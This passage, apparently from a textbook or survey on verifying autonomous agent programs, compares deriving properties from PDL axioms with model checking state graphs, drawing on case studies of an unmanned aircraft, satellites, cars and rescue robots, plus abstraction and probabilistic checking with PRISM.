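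The example is another cruise control, with four percepts for whether it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. The verifiers assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. Applied to each combination of percepts separately, these assumptions leave 10 of the 16. The verifiers checked that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe again that it is safe or that it is braking. The check took 32 minutes and 4,906 states in the unrestricted environment, and 8 minutes and 1,677 states with the assumptions.

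The verifiers then removed the program's ability to overrule a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. The new program violated the property in the unrestricted environment but still satisfied it under the assumptions, because the driver was assumed never to do anything that needed overruling. When they ran it in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected the broken assumption and gave a warning. The warning comes only after the assumption has failed, so the system still needs a safe way to respond.

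Monitors also can't check every assumption. They can detect violations of safety properties, but the fairness assumption about `suck` is a liveness property. Even after a thousand failures the next attempt might succeed, so a monitor can never detect a violation of this assumption.

We can replace it with a stronger assumption that a monitor can check, for example that `suck` never fails more than three times in a row. The agent then needs at most eight attempts to clean both rooms, with a recharge between attempts, so it finishes within 15 cycles. If `suck` fails a fourth time in a row, the monitor can report that the 15-cycle bound no longer applies.

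### An unmanned aircraft

The choice between an unrestricted environment and a more detailed one was a central question for Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. They wrote a Gwendolen agent that controls a simulated aircraft from the ramp of one airport to the ramp of another. The agent gets its information from seven subsystems, which it asks in turn:

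- air traffic control
- a sensor that detects nearby aircraft
- reports on weather and closed airspace
- the fuel system
- navigation
- the route planner
- the aircraft's own status

They formulated 23 properties for AJPF. Eight came from the Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow. The other 15 came from interviews with experts about airmanship, which covers what a competent pilot does beyond the written rules. One property was that the agent never believes it is taxiing without believing it has clearance to taxi.

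Most of the checks used an environment model that contained only the possible messages from the subsystems. An intruder was represented by a message that one was near, without positions or speeds. This was enough to prove that whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually switches to its emergency phase. Webster and colleagues used this one formula for three different rules, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must both turn right. Because the formula does not mention turning right, they had to assume that the route planner chooses a route to the right and that the flight controls follow it; otherwise, the aircraft would not obey the rule.

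Such a model also cannot be used to show that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet away from others, because it contains no distances. A second model, built for this rule, includes headings, speeds and positions. An intruder flies straight towards the aircraft at the same height and never changes course. The rule held for all 1,001 sensor ranges tested, from 5,096 to 6,096 metres in one-metre steps.

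They compared this model with a detailed flight simulator. With the longest sensor range, the smallest distance between the aircraft was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator. The difference arose partly because the modelled aircraft changed its heading instantly. When they gave it a realistic turn rate, the distance fell to 929 feet, and the rule still held for every sensor range. Even then, the model overstated the distance by 109 feet, so a result only slightly above 500 feet would have been weak evidence.

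More detail can also make a result less general. In the simple model, the message about an intruder may or may not arrive at any moment, and the checker tries both possibilities. In the detailed model, the message arrives only when an intruder actually comes within range. If the modelled intruder never came within range, the checker would never examine how the agent reacts. The 500-foot result covers a single intruder on a single course, whereas the result about the emergency phase covers any intruder that the sensor reports. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

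One property failed at first. The agent was supposed to delete every belief about its fuel level eventually, so that it would never hold an old and a new value at the same time. AJPF found a violation after 28 states, in less than six minutes. The agent received a fuel reading at three points of the mission but deleted it at only two. With two different readings, it might have approved a route for which the aircraft didn't have enough fuel. The simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. After the correction, the check explored 365 states in two hours and found no violation.

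### Events that nobody listed

Suppose we had not thought of returning dirt. The axioms would then still include

Broom1 ∧ Bclean1 → [moveR]Bclean1

This frame axiom rules out room 1 getting dirty while the agent moves away. The state graph would likewise have no transition from a clean room to a dirty one. We could prove blind commitment from the axioms and confirm it on the graph, but both results would be wrong about the real house.

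Both methods take the possible events from the same specification, so their agreement is not evidence that the environment model is right. Because the axioms are sound and complete for the models of that specification, a correct proof and a correct search must agree. Using both can reveal a mistake in a proof or a fault in a tool, but not an event missing from the specification.

An unrestricted environment makes it harder to leave something out, because the verifier lists percepts instead of their causes. If `clean1` is on the list, the environment may remove it at any time, whether because of muddy shoes, a pet, an open window or something nobody thought of.

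The list of percepts may still be incomplete. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues chose the percepts by hand and would like to automate this step so that nobody overlooks an input. Their satellite study also excluded corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents. Because percepts changed only when the agent acted, the study did not cover a thruster that breaks while the agent is choosing a plan.

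A monitor can catch some of these omissions. It reports any percept that the trace expression does not allow, even one that nobody foresaw. But if no sensor registers the event, the monitor has nothing to report, and the agent continues to believe that the room is clean.

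## What each route can establish and what it costs

An event missing from the specification undermines both a proof and a search, so this risk is no reason to prefer either method. The methods differ in how much one result covers, how much of the work a machine can do, and what the user learns when an attempt fails.

| | Deriving the property from axioms | Checking the state graph |
|---|---|---|
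| Scope of the result | every state of every model that satisfies the axioms, and sometimes many programs at once | one program, from the given start states, in one environment model |
| Infinite or unbounded domains | possible by induction, in a logic with quantifiers | not directly: somebody has to fix a size or find a finite abstraction |
| Automation | complete in principle for PDL, partial for first-order and higher-order logic | complete if time and memory suffice |
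| Human effort | writing axioms, finding invariants and lemmas | writing the environment model, keeping the graph small |
| What failure tells the user | often only that there is no proof yet | a run that violates the property, or nothing if memory runs out |
| What the user must trust | the axioms, their match with the program, the prover | the environment model, the interpreter or translator, the checker |
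| Work after a change to the program | only the steps that involve the changed part, but a person may have to repair them | the whole search, but a machine repeats it |

### What the complexity results measure

Deciding whether a PDL formula is valid is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can do it in time exponential in the formula's length, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated into it in polynomial time. So no algorithm can decide the validity of every PDL formula in polynomial time. This is proven, while the corresponding claim about NP-complete problems is still a conjecture. But the result concerns the worst case, and the "virtually instantaneous" answer from MSPASS showed that the cleaning agent is far from the worst case.

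Checking a formula on a finite graph that we already have is much cheaper. For PDL the time is polynomial in the length of the formula and the size of the graph. The same goes for computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic in which "on every path" or "on some path" comes directly before each temporal operator. The reason is that a checker can work out, for each part of the formula, the set of states where it is true. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, define the CTL operators as smallest or largest sets of this kind. For "on every path, eventually done", we need the smallest set that contains every state where done is true and every state whose successors all belong to the set. On the cleaning agent's graph of eight states, we find it in four rounds:

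```
round 1   P3, Q3, end    done is true in these states
round 2   P2, Q2         their only successors are P3 and Q3
round 3   P1, Q1         their only successors are P2 and Q2
round 4   start          both its successors, P1 and Q1, are in the set
```

Each round either adds a state or ends the calculation, so there are never many more rounds than states.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula describes a single run, and a program has the property if every run satisfies the formula. The search with Büchi automata described earlier checks LTL formulas. Its running time is linear in the size of the graph but exponential in the length of the formula, because the automaton may need a separate state for every combination of truth values of the formula's parts, so ten parts can require 1,024 states. Most properties are short enough for this not to matter, but it can become a problem when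 the verifier writes assumptions about the environment into the property. In the satellite study, which did this, the automaton for three breakable thrusters became too large to build.

CTL takes less computation to check than LTL, but it cannot express the fairness assumption that `suck` succeeds infinitely often if the agent uses it infinitely often. LTL can express that assumption, but not that success always remains possible. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff 2010) describes how Ezekiel and Lomuscio use this kind of property after injecting faults into a model. One CTL formula requires that the system can always recover from a fault, and a stronger one requires that it always does recover. When `suck` may fail, the cleaning agent satisfies the first kind of requirement but not the second.

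The polynomial time bound for checking and the exponential time bound for proving can't be compared directly, because they measure different inputs. A prover's input is a formula such as start → [vac³]done, which is about as long as the program. A checker's input is the state graph, which may be exponentially larger than the program because of state explosion. Each room we add to the cleaning agent's house adds a rule and a few lines of action specification but more than doubles the number of states.

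To compare the two routes fairly, we have to measure the time and memory each needs relative to the program text. For a program over propositions, deciding whether the agent can reach a given configuration is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough, since one can follow a guessed run while storing only its current configuration, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. A checker that stores every visited state may also need exponential memory.

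The EXPTIME figure is also too high for SimpleAPL. It applies to PDL in general, where the axioms may leave the results of actions open. In SimpleAPL the current beliefs and goals determine what each action does, so they also determine whether a PDL formula is true. One could decide validity by testing the formula at every combination of beliefs and goals, again in polynomial memory. The naive translation, with its 64 instances of A3 per action, comes close to doing this. For SimpleAPL, then, neither method has a decisive theoretical advantage, and they differ mainly in which states they cover.

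### Halpern and Vardi's case for models

The best-known argument for checking comes from knowledge representation. In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving* (1991), Halpern and Vardi proposed representing an agent's knowledge by a semantic model instead of a set of formulas, and checking whether a formula is true in that model.

One advantage of a model is that it also represents what the agent does not know. Suppose a cleaning agent knows that exactly one of its two rooms is dirty, and nothing more about the dirt. The model has two possible situations, one with room 1 dirty and one with room 2 dirty. The agent knows only what is true in both, so it doesn't know which room is dirty. We cannot derive this from the formula "the agent knows that exactly one room is dirty" alone, because the formula is also true of an agent that knows which one. We would have to add that this is all the agent knows,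 and ordinary epistemic logic has no formula for that.

The two routes also differ in how much computation they need. Deciding whether one propositional formula follows from another is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case, whereas evaluating a formula in a given situation takes a single pass through the formula. The difference is larger in first-order logic, where no algorithm can decide the validity of every formula, but evaluating a formula in a finite model always terminates.

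The argument applies quite directly to agent programs. A program, a start state and an environment model together determine a graph of reachable states, and the user usually wants to know about that graph rather than all the states the axioms allow.

### Where one model is not enough

The proposal to check every reachable state assumes that somebody can supply the model. Wooldridge and Ciancarini had doubted this for agent programs, but SimpleAPL's operational semantics generates the graph of reachable states. The environment is harder to model. If the axioms don't specify how often dirt returns, any theorem derived from them holds however often it does, but a graph needs a branch for each possibility.

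*Logic without Model Theory* rejects the model-based view more fundamentally. It argues that computers and people both reason with sentences in an internal language, and that observations enter the knowledge base as sentences too. This describes many agent programs well, since they receive percepts as literals and look them up in a belief base. But its argument concerns how an agent should reason. A verifier works from outside the agent and can build a model of it even if the agent has none, so the argument has less force against state-graph checking than against the original proposal it answers.

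Unbounded systems are a more serious difficulty. Winikoff's example is a robot that clears rubbish from a square grid of any size. It can move to any location, sense how much rubbish is there, pick some up, and drop what it carries into a bin. The robot senses any location that it doesn't yet know. It picks up rubbish when it finds some, takes it to a bin, and then moves to another location that is dirty or unknown. Let h be the amount that it carries and N the largest amount in any location. Winikoff defines

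M = h/2 + Σ w(ℓ)

where the sum runs over all locations ℓ, and w(ℓ) is the amount of rubbish the robot believes to be at ℓ, or N + 1 if it doesn't know. M is zero exactly when the robot carries nothing and believes that every location is clean. The four actions affect M as follows:

- `sense` replaces a term N + 1 with a term of at most N.
- `pick` transfers t units from the location to the robot, so M falls by t and rises by t/2.
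- `drop` sets h to zero, so M falls by h/2.
- `move` leaves M unchanged, but the rules never allow two moves in a row.

M therefore keeps falling until it reaches zero, when the robot has finished. This argument holds for a grid of any size. Winikoff also ran the program from every starting configuration within small limits, though no number of such experiments can cover every grid. With two locations, there were 33,600 configurations, and running them took less than three seconds. With four, there were 35,840,000, and running them took 44 minutes.

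Enumeration gave a more precise answer than the proof for the small grid. With four locations and no false beliefs at the start, the robot travelled a distance of 6.18 on average and 26 at worst, and only 4 of the 57,344 starting configurations led to the worst case. The proof also gives an upper limit on the distance. Every action except `move` lowers M by at least 1/2, so the robot uses at most 2M of these actions and at most 2M moves. In this experiment M is at most 18 and no move is longer than 2, so the distance is at most 72. The same argument gives a bound for every grid, but on this one the bound is almost three times the true maximum.

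Proof can also cover a whole family of programs. The commitment proof holds for any program built from the cleaning agent's four actions, and the proofs about agent languages hold for every program in the language. A checker can cover a finite family by making the choice of program the first step of the run and exploring every choice. With three optional rules, for example, it searches eight programs. It cannot cover every possible SimpleAPL program this way, because there are infinitely many.

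### What a failed attempt means

When a checker finds that a property meant to hold in all runs fails in at least one, it returns a counterexample, and the user has to decide whether the program or the environment model is wrong.

A failed proof leaves more to work out. The cleaning agent has given us an example of each of three explanations:

- The property may be false, as [vac³]done is for the program without `moveL`.
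- An axiom may be missing. Without A1, the proof of [vac³]done fails even for the correct program.
- A lemma may be missing. The induction on "both rooms are clean or the agent still has a goal" fails until we strengthen the formula, although the claim is true.

When a PDL prover finds no proof, it can in principle describe a state in which the formula is false. That state might be one where the agent leaves room 1 dirty, which really happens; one where the agent has a goal it has already achieved, which SimpleAPL rules out; or one where a room is dirty and the agent has no goal for it, which is possible but unreachable from the start state. The description doesn't show which of the three cases applies, so somebody who knows the program has to work that out. In first-order and higher-order logic, the search may also run forever, and then the user doesn't know whether a longer search would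 have found a proof.

Checkers can also run out of time or memory before they finish. Any violation found by then is real in the model, but finding none proves nothing about the unexplored states. An unfinished proof is often more useful, because the lemmas already proved remain true and may help in another attempt.

A failed check does not always produce a run that demonstrates the failure. If ⟨vac³⟩done is false, every run of three cycles ends with a dirty room, and the checker would have to show the user all of those runs to demonstrate it. For properties of this form, the checker can give the user a single run to inspect only when the check succeeds.

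### What the user has to trust

A result from either route depends on several programs and definitions being correct. A proof about the cleaning agent depends on the action specification, the translation of the program into vac, the theorem that connects vac to the operational semantics, and the prover. Isabelle shortens this list by checking every proof step with a small kernel. A check with AJPF depends on the environment model, the interpreter, the rules for recognising a state that the search has already visited, and the underlying Java model checker.

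A proof assistant can produce a proof that another person or program can check again. A model checker that finds no violation often reports only that fact. For a safety property, it could also save the set of states it reached, which is in effect an invariant found by the machine. A much simpler program could then confirm that the set contains the start state, that no step leads out of it, and that the property holds in every state in it.

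Neither kind of evidence protects the user from a false assumption. Winikoff's proof about the robot assumes that the grid contains a bin and that the robot's beliefs about rubbish are true. He first left both assumptions unstated to show how easily they go unnoticed. If the robot believes there is rubbish in an empty location, `pick` transfers zero units, M doesn't fall, and the robot goes on picking forever. If it believes that a dirty location is clean, it never goes there and stops with the job unfinished. Winikoff observed both errors when he ran the program. A checker whose environment model contained the same assumptions would have missed them too.

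He also recalls binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Programmers had relied for years on a version with a published proof when a bug turned up in the Java library. The code adds two positions in the list to find the middle, and for a very large list the sum exceeds the largest integer the machine can represent. The proof had treated integers as unlimited. The bug appears in Java only when a list has more than about a billion entries, so an exhaustive check of small lists would not have found it either.

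### What to redo when the program changes

If we change the condition of one planning rule, the instances of A3 and the invariant behind the commitment proof stay valid, because both concern actions. In the proof of [vac³]done, we only have to reconsider the condition for the changed rule in each cycle. If we add an action such as `spill`, the commitment proof needs one new row in its table. The work may be small, but when a step fails, a person has to decide whether to repair the proof or the program.

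A checker normally repeats the entire search after a change, since changing one rule can alter the graph almost anywhere. The repeat uses machine time rather than human time. After Webster and colleagues corrected how the aircraft agent handled fuel readings, the new check ran for two hours and nobody had to construct a new argument. This is a considerable advantage for a program that changes every day, as long as the graph stays small enough to search.

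Proofs are easier to reuse when a program has separate parts. If φ → [ρ₁]ψ and ψ → [ρ₂]χ are theorems, then so is φ → [ρ₁; ρ₂]χ, and a change to ρ₂ leaves the first theorem intact. Winikoff notes that successful tests of two subgoals, by contrast, don't show that the agent can achieve them in sequence, because achieving the first may leave the agent in a situation that the tests of the second never covered. A checker can also handle the parts separately if it checks ρ₂ from every state that satisfies ψ, but somebody then has to find a suitable ψ, as in a proof.

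### Which method researchers choose

Alechina and colleagues chose proof because they knew of no model checker for PDL in 2010. That reason is much weaker today, because PDL translates into the modal μ-calculus, which the mCRL2 toolset can check on state graphs. The μ-calculus defines properties using smallest and largest sets, like the one we calculated above. For example, [vac\*]φ is true in the largest set of states in which φ holds and which no cycle of vac leaves. mCRL2 also lets users write sequences, choices and repetitions of actions inside the box and diamond. A SimpleAPL user would still have to translate the program into mCRL2's language and make sure the translation is faithful. Model checking was already possible for LTL in 2010, and Alechina and colleagues mention researchers who had encoded similar agent languages in Maude and used its LTL checker.

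Model checking is the more common choice for agents, although the best available count combines it with other methods. *Agent systems verification* (Abu Bakar and Selamat, 2018) classified 231 studies published between 1995 and January 2017. The largest group, with 96 works or 44 per cent, used model checking, formal methods or model-based verification. Testing and debugging during development followed with 36 works, and runtime verification with 20. The paper's percentages correspond to a total of 218 works, not 231.

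Their figures for temporal properties allow a more direct comparison. Of the 47 works that checked such properties, more than 30 used model checking or a variant of it, and they cite only two that used theorem proving. These publication counts don't show how many verifications succeeded or how large the programs were. The database search also required the phrase "agent system" or "multi-agent system", so it could miss work on single agent programs, which includes much of the work on proof, unless another selected paper cited it.

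Experience outside agent programming probably contributed to the preference. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis won the 2007 Turing Award for their work on model checking. Vardi wrote in his introduction to their Turing lecture that the method often lets engineers in the electronics industry design complex systems with considerable assurance that their initial designs are correct. Agent researchers could adapt mature tools such as Spin and Java PathFinder, as Bordini, Dennis and their colleagues did.

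### Winikoff's doubts about realistic systems

In 2010 Winikoff found that both methods had succeeded only on "toy" programs. His example for model checking was a six-line contract-net program with three agents. Using derivation from axioms, Alechina and colleagues had verified a single agent with a few plans and propositional beliefs.

Part of this criticism is now out of date, since the satellite and aircraft studies checked agents with more realistic tasks. But most of these checks were feasible because the verifiers replaced the physical world with short lists of percepts or messages, and the vGOAL experiments show that size is still a problem. Proofs about individual programs have progressed less, and Jensen's machine-checked agent of 2022 is still very small.

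Winikoff also cites an analysis of BDI programs that found more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible behaviours for a modest tree of goals and plans, and more than 10¹¹ for a sample from an industrial workflow application. He uses these numbers mainly against testing. They are less relevant to model checking because they count runs, not states. Suppose an agent makes 333 choices in a row, each between two actions that lead to the same next state. It has 2³³³ possible runs, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰, but its graph has only 1,000 states if we count one intermediate state for each action. A tester cannot cover every run, but a model checker can visit every state almost at once. The agent becomes hard to check if it stores its choices, because the runs then end in different states.

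Other doubts concern what the methods leave out, which faster tools would not fix. Winikoff quotes an analysis by Donald MacKenzie of about 1,100 deaths in computer-related accidents up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused more than 90 per cent of them, physical faults about 4 per cent, and software errors no more than 3 per cent. A proof that a program meets its specification could have prevented only some of the deaths caused by software errors. The figures are old, and autonomous agents make decisions that human operators once made, so the share of software errors may be different for such systems. Still, neither method covers the operator's behaviour unless somebody includes it in the model.

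The specification itself may be the hardest part. "Eventually all the rubbish is gone" is too strong if a wall blocks part of the grid, since no robot could achieve it. It is also too weak, because a robot that needs a hundred years satisfies it. To address the first problem, Winikoff requires success only where success is possible:

(I ∧ ∃A [A]G) → [P]G

Here I describes the start state, A is any sequence of the robot's actions, G is the goal, and P is the robot's program. Under the usual PDL semantics, the condition is too easy to satisfy because [A]G is trivially true when the robot cannot carry out A. Adding ⟨A⟩G, which is true only if the robot can carry out A and reach G, corrects this.

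Winikoff also describes a problem case in which a prize lies behind one of two doors and the agent may open only one. Some action wins the prize, so success is possible in the sense of the formula, but the agent has no way to know which action it is. A fair specification would have to express whether the agent could choose a successful sequence using the information it has. Winikoff expected such specifications to be considerably harder to verify than "eventually G", but he had not yet tried to verify one.

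## Combining proof and state-graph checking

A single verification can use both methods. A model checker can search the agent program, and a proof can then use the result as a premise, alongside others about sensors, brakes or other agents. A proof can also come first and show that a small model can stand in for a system too large to search.

### From the agent's decisions to the whole system

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) divide an autonomous system into three layers, each with its own kind of evidence. The agent makes the high-level choices, and they verify it formally. For the control software below it, such as an autopilot, they propose mathematical analysis and tests in simulation. For the hardware they propose tests in the real environment. Their method has four steps:

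1. Model the agent's behaviour and describe its inputs and outputs.
2. Model check the agent in an unrestricted environment to establish some property φ.
3. Write down what engineers know about the rest of the system as logical statements, and derive a property of the whole from these statements and φ.
4. If the agent changes, return to step 1. If knowledge of the environment changes, revise step 3.

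Suppose an agent drives a car that must not hit obstacles. Let `obstacle` mean that something is in the car's path. We can then use four premises:

| | Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always (obstacle → B obstacle) | tests of the sensor |
| 2 | always (B obstacle → brake) | model checking of the agent program |
| 3 | always (obstacle ∧ brake → ¬collision) | a proof about the car's motion, using braking forces measured in tests |
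| 4 | always (¬obstacle → ¬collision) | an assumption about what can cause a collision |

If there is no obstacle at a given moment of a run, premise 4 rules out a collision. If there is one, the agent believes so by premise 1 and brakes by premise 2, so premise 3 rules out a collision. The car therefore never collides.

Premise 4 is false if another car hits ours from behind. The premise is easy to forget because "obstacles are detected", "the agent brakes" and "braking avoids collisions" sound like enough without it.

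The premises also treat detection and braking as simultaneous. If we allow for delays by writing "eventually B obstacle" and "eventually brake", we can derive only that the car eventually brakes for every obstacle, which is also true of a car that brakes after the crash. We need time limits. Suppose the sensor reports a stationary obstacle within 0.2 seconds, the agent reacts within another 0.3, and the car travels at 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres afterwards, so the sensor needs a range of at least 30 metres. AJPF cannot establish the 0.3-second reaction time, because its property language can express the order of events but not their duration, so someone has to measure it.

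If the car hits something, the derivation helps to find the cause. Either the agent had a false belief, or it knew about the obstacle and did not brake. Fisher and colleagues regard the second as more serious, and model checking can exclude it. They compare this with aircraft certification, which usually assumes that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. For an agent, one can check the corresponding assumption.

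### A proof about motion and a check of the program

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* combines model checking with an existing proof about cars on a motorway. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to prove that cars don't collide if they obey a control rule. Under this rule, a car may always brake, and may remain still once it has stopped. It may hold its speed or accelerate only if it is a safe distance behind the car in front.

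To calculate the safe distance, one assumes the worst. The following car, at position x_f with speed v_f, accelerates at its maximum rate A for the whole reaction time ε and then brakes at only the minimum rate b. The leading car, at x_l with speed v_l, brakes at the maximum rate B. The distance is safe if the follower still stops behind the leader:

x_f + εv_f + Aε²/2 + (v_f + Aε)²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B)

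The formula printed in the paper appears to omit the εv_f terms, which include the distance the car covers at its current speed while it reacts. AJPF would not detect such a mistake, because it treats `safe` as a percept that may be present or absent, regardless of how the car calculates it.

The agent program adds goals to the control rule, such as driving at the speed limit. AJPF verified that the agent accelerates only when it believes `safe`. The rule in the KeYmaera proof also requires the car to brake when it is too close, so a car that holds its speed in that situation satisfies the verified property but breaks the rule. The agent has a plan for braking when it loses the belief `safe`, so AJPF could check the braking requirement too. Until someone checks it, the collision theorem does not apply to this agent, even if its sensors are perfect.

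### Finding a person in the rubble

In another example from the same paper, an automatic prover carries out the final derivation. A robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried after an earthquake. AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. The derivation adds three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square.
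- It believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- The person does not move.

Suppose the robot never believes it sees the person. By the verified property and the assumption about movement, it actually visits every square, including the person's. There it must believe it sees the person, which contradicts the supposition. So at some point it believes it sees the person, and because the sensor is correct, they are in the same square. The Logics Workbench, a prover for modal and temporal logics, derived this automatically. If the person can move, the derivation fails, because the two might keep missing each other.

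The same method can combine results about several agents. A second robot lifts the rubble, and the verifiers can check each robot separately, allowing for messages that may not arrive. They can show that the searcher always tells the lifter when it has found someone, and that the lifter, after receiving such a message, eventually believes the person is free. If every message arrives, then whenever the searcher finds someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free.

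Checking agents separately can involve far fewer states than checking them together. In the satellite study, checking that the leader eventually believes its four followers are in line covered 1,381 states, and checking one follower covered 472. Separate checks of the leader and all four followers would cover about 3,300 states. Multiplying the five sizes gives a rough upper limit of 69 trillion states for a joint search, although the real number would probably be far lower because the agents restrict which messages the others receive.

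The leader's check assumes that each follower eventually reports that it is holding its position. The follower's check shows that a follower sends this report if its planning and movement succeed. In that case, the leader's check only has to assume that messages are delivered.

Such arguments must not be circular. Suppose each of two agents replies to every message it receives but never writes first. "If A writes, B writes" and "if B writes, A writes" are both true, but neither agent ever writes. The satellite team avoids this problem because the leader assigns the positions before waiting for replies.

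### Generating the graph once

AJPF normally regenerates the state graph for every property, which is slow. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster use AJPF to generate the graph once and another tool to check the properties.

The user first lists the propositions that the properties will mention, such as "the leader believes agent 1 is in position". AJPF then explores the whole program, numbers each state, and records its successors and which propositions are true in it. To use Spin, AJPF writes this graph in Promela, so nobody has to model the agent by hand. Each state becomes a labelled block that sets the propositions and jumps to a successor.

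They tested this on a satellite leader by checking six properties. The basic property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened, and each of the others added one more assumption.

| Assumptions | AJPF alone | AJPF and Spin together | Spin's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s | 4 s |
| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 9 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 37 s | 7 s |
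| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 29 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s | 16 s |
| 5 | failed | 22 min 27 s | 24 s |

For a single property, exporting the graph saves little or no time. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, an earlier paper, Dennis, Fisher and Webster found that exporting was faster for all five properties that AJPF could check alone, but never by more than 70 seconds.

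The saving comes from reusing the graph. AJPF alone took about 80 minutes to check five of the six properties. The graph for the last property contains all the propositions, so generating it once and using it in Spin for all six checks would take about 23 minutes. AJPF could not check the last property because it ran out of stack space while building the property's automaton. A specialised translator built the automaton for Spin, which made it possible to check this longer formula.

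The export has disadvantages too. AJPF can no longer stop a run as soon as an "eventually" property comes true, because another property may depend on what happens later. A property that mentions a belief missing from the list requires a new graph. For certification, developers may have to provide evidence that both Spin and AJPF are reliable.

### Adding probabilities

AJPF can also export the graph to PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. To support this, Dennis and colleagues added a Java class for random choices. When the program runs normally, the class picks one option at random according to given probabilities. Inside AJPF, the class makes the checker explore every option and label each option's step in the graph with its probability.

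In one example, an unmanned aircraft has a sensor that detects a possible collision 90 per cent of the time. PRISM can calculate the probability that the aircraft always evades when a collision threatens, a property that AJPF's own property language cannot express. PRISM returned 0.9, both for a program with three plans and for a larger one that includes taxiing, take-off and landing. This result was predictable from the sensor's accuracy, so the experiment mainly tested the translation. The graphs had between 16 and 408 states. AJPF generated each in under 20 seconds, and PRISM then took 1.3 seconds.

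In one model from the earlier paper by Dennis and colleagues, the aircraft also received instructions to land or change its heading. The probability that it would evade a perceptible collision was then only 30 per cent, because it sometimes landed or turned instead. Testing the sensor alone could not have revealed this, since the result depends on how the agent interacts with the rest of the system.

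Suppose each use of `suck` by the cleaning agent succeeds with probability 0.8. Our earlier check with a fairness assumption showed only that both rooms eventually become clean. With probabilities, we can calculate that the chance of both being clean is 0.64 within three cycles, 0.896 within five, and about 0.973 within seven.

The export to PRISM produces a discrete-time Markov chain, a graph in which every choice has a probability, but our agent's choice between the two rooms has no probability. PRISM also accepts Markov decision processes, which allow such choices, and computes the lowest and highest probability that a property holds over all ways of making them. In our example, these two probabilities are equal because the number of attempts doesn't depend on which room comes first.

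### Proving that a small model is enough

An unrestricted environment can stand in for the real one because every real run also occurs in the model. The same idea, usually called abstraction, can replace a huge or infinite system with a small one. We map each state of the original system to a state of the small model and prove three things:

- The original start state maps to the model's start state.
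- Whenever the original system can take a step, the model can take the corresponding step.
- The model records every fact that the property mentions.

Every run of the original system then has a counterpart in the model, so any temporal property that holds for all runs of the model also holds for all runs of the original.

Consider again the cleaning agent for a house with n rooms, where n is at least 2. With twenty rooms it has millions of states. Suppose we care only about room 1. We then record whether room 1 is dirty, whether any other room is dirty, and whether the battery is charged, and ignore everything else. This gives eight states for a house of any size:

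| State | Room 1 | Other rooms | Battery | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (start) | dirty | some dirty | charged | b, c, d |
| b | dirty | some dirty | flat | a |
| c | dirty | all clean | flat | e |
| d | clean | some dirty | flat | f |
| e | dirty | all clean | charged | g |
| f | clean | some dirty | charged | d, g |
| g | clean | all clean | flat | h |
| h | clean | all clean | charged | none |

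A checker can immediately confirm that room 1 never becomes dirty again after the agent has cleaned it, and this result holds for every n. But when checking "eventually room 1 is clean", it reports the loop a, b, a as a counterexample, in which the agent cleans other rooms forever. This can't happen in a real house, because each step from a to b cleans a room and clean rooms stay clean, so a house with n rooms allows fewer than n of these steps.

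The model cannot represent this argument because it doesn't count rooms, but we can add the argument's conclusion as an assumption that the step from a to b occurs only finitely often. No other loop keeps room 1 dirty, so the check now succeeds. The model may allow steps that the real agent cannot take, so we also have to show that the real agent does not stop while room 1 is dirty. It does not stop because the recharging rule applies if the battery is flat, and the room-1 rule applies if it is charged. Room 1 therefore eventually becomes clean in a house of any size. The same argument works for the other rooms, so eventually all are clean.

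For this agent, a proof that counts the dirty rooms would have been enough. Abstraction is more useful when a program has many interacting rules, which a checker handles well, but the size of its state graph comes from something simple, such as the number of rooms.

A theorem can also guarantee a finite model for every program in a language. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) proves such a theorem for the Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA), a simplified relative of AgentSpeak. A state consists of the current beliefs, the latest changes to them, and the position reached in each plan. There are finitely many of each, so the state graph is finite. If the designer supplies probabilities for percepts and for the results of actions, every LISA program can be modelled as a Markov decision process, or as a Markov chain if the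 agent never has to choose between plans. A translator produces the PRISM model automatically, and the agent can query this model during operation to compare the likely results of different plans.

The theorem's condition for the Markov chain is slightly too weak. It requires all plans to have different triggering conditions, but different conditions can be true together. Suppose that when the battery becomes charged, one plan applies if room 1 is dirty and another applies if room 2 is dirty. If both rooms are dirty, the agent has to choose between them. So the theorem must also require that no two plans for the same event can apply at once.

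### Programs with learned components

Neither method works on some components. A neural network that classifies camera images has no list of preconditions and postconditions to turn into axioms, and nobody can enumerate all possible images. But the agent program receives only the network's labels, such as `obstacle`. If the list of labels is finite, the verifier can treat them as percepts in an unrestricted environment. The check then covers every sequence of labels, including sequences in which some labels are wrong.

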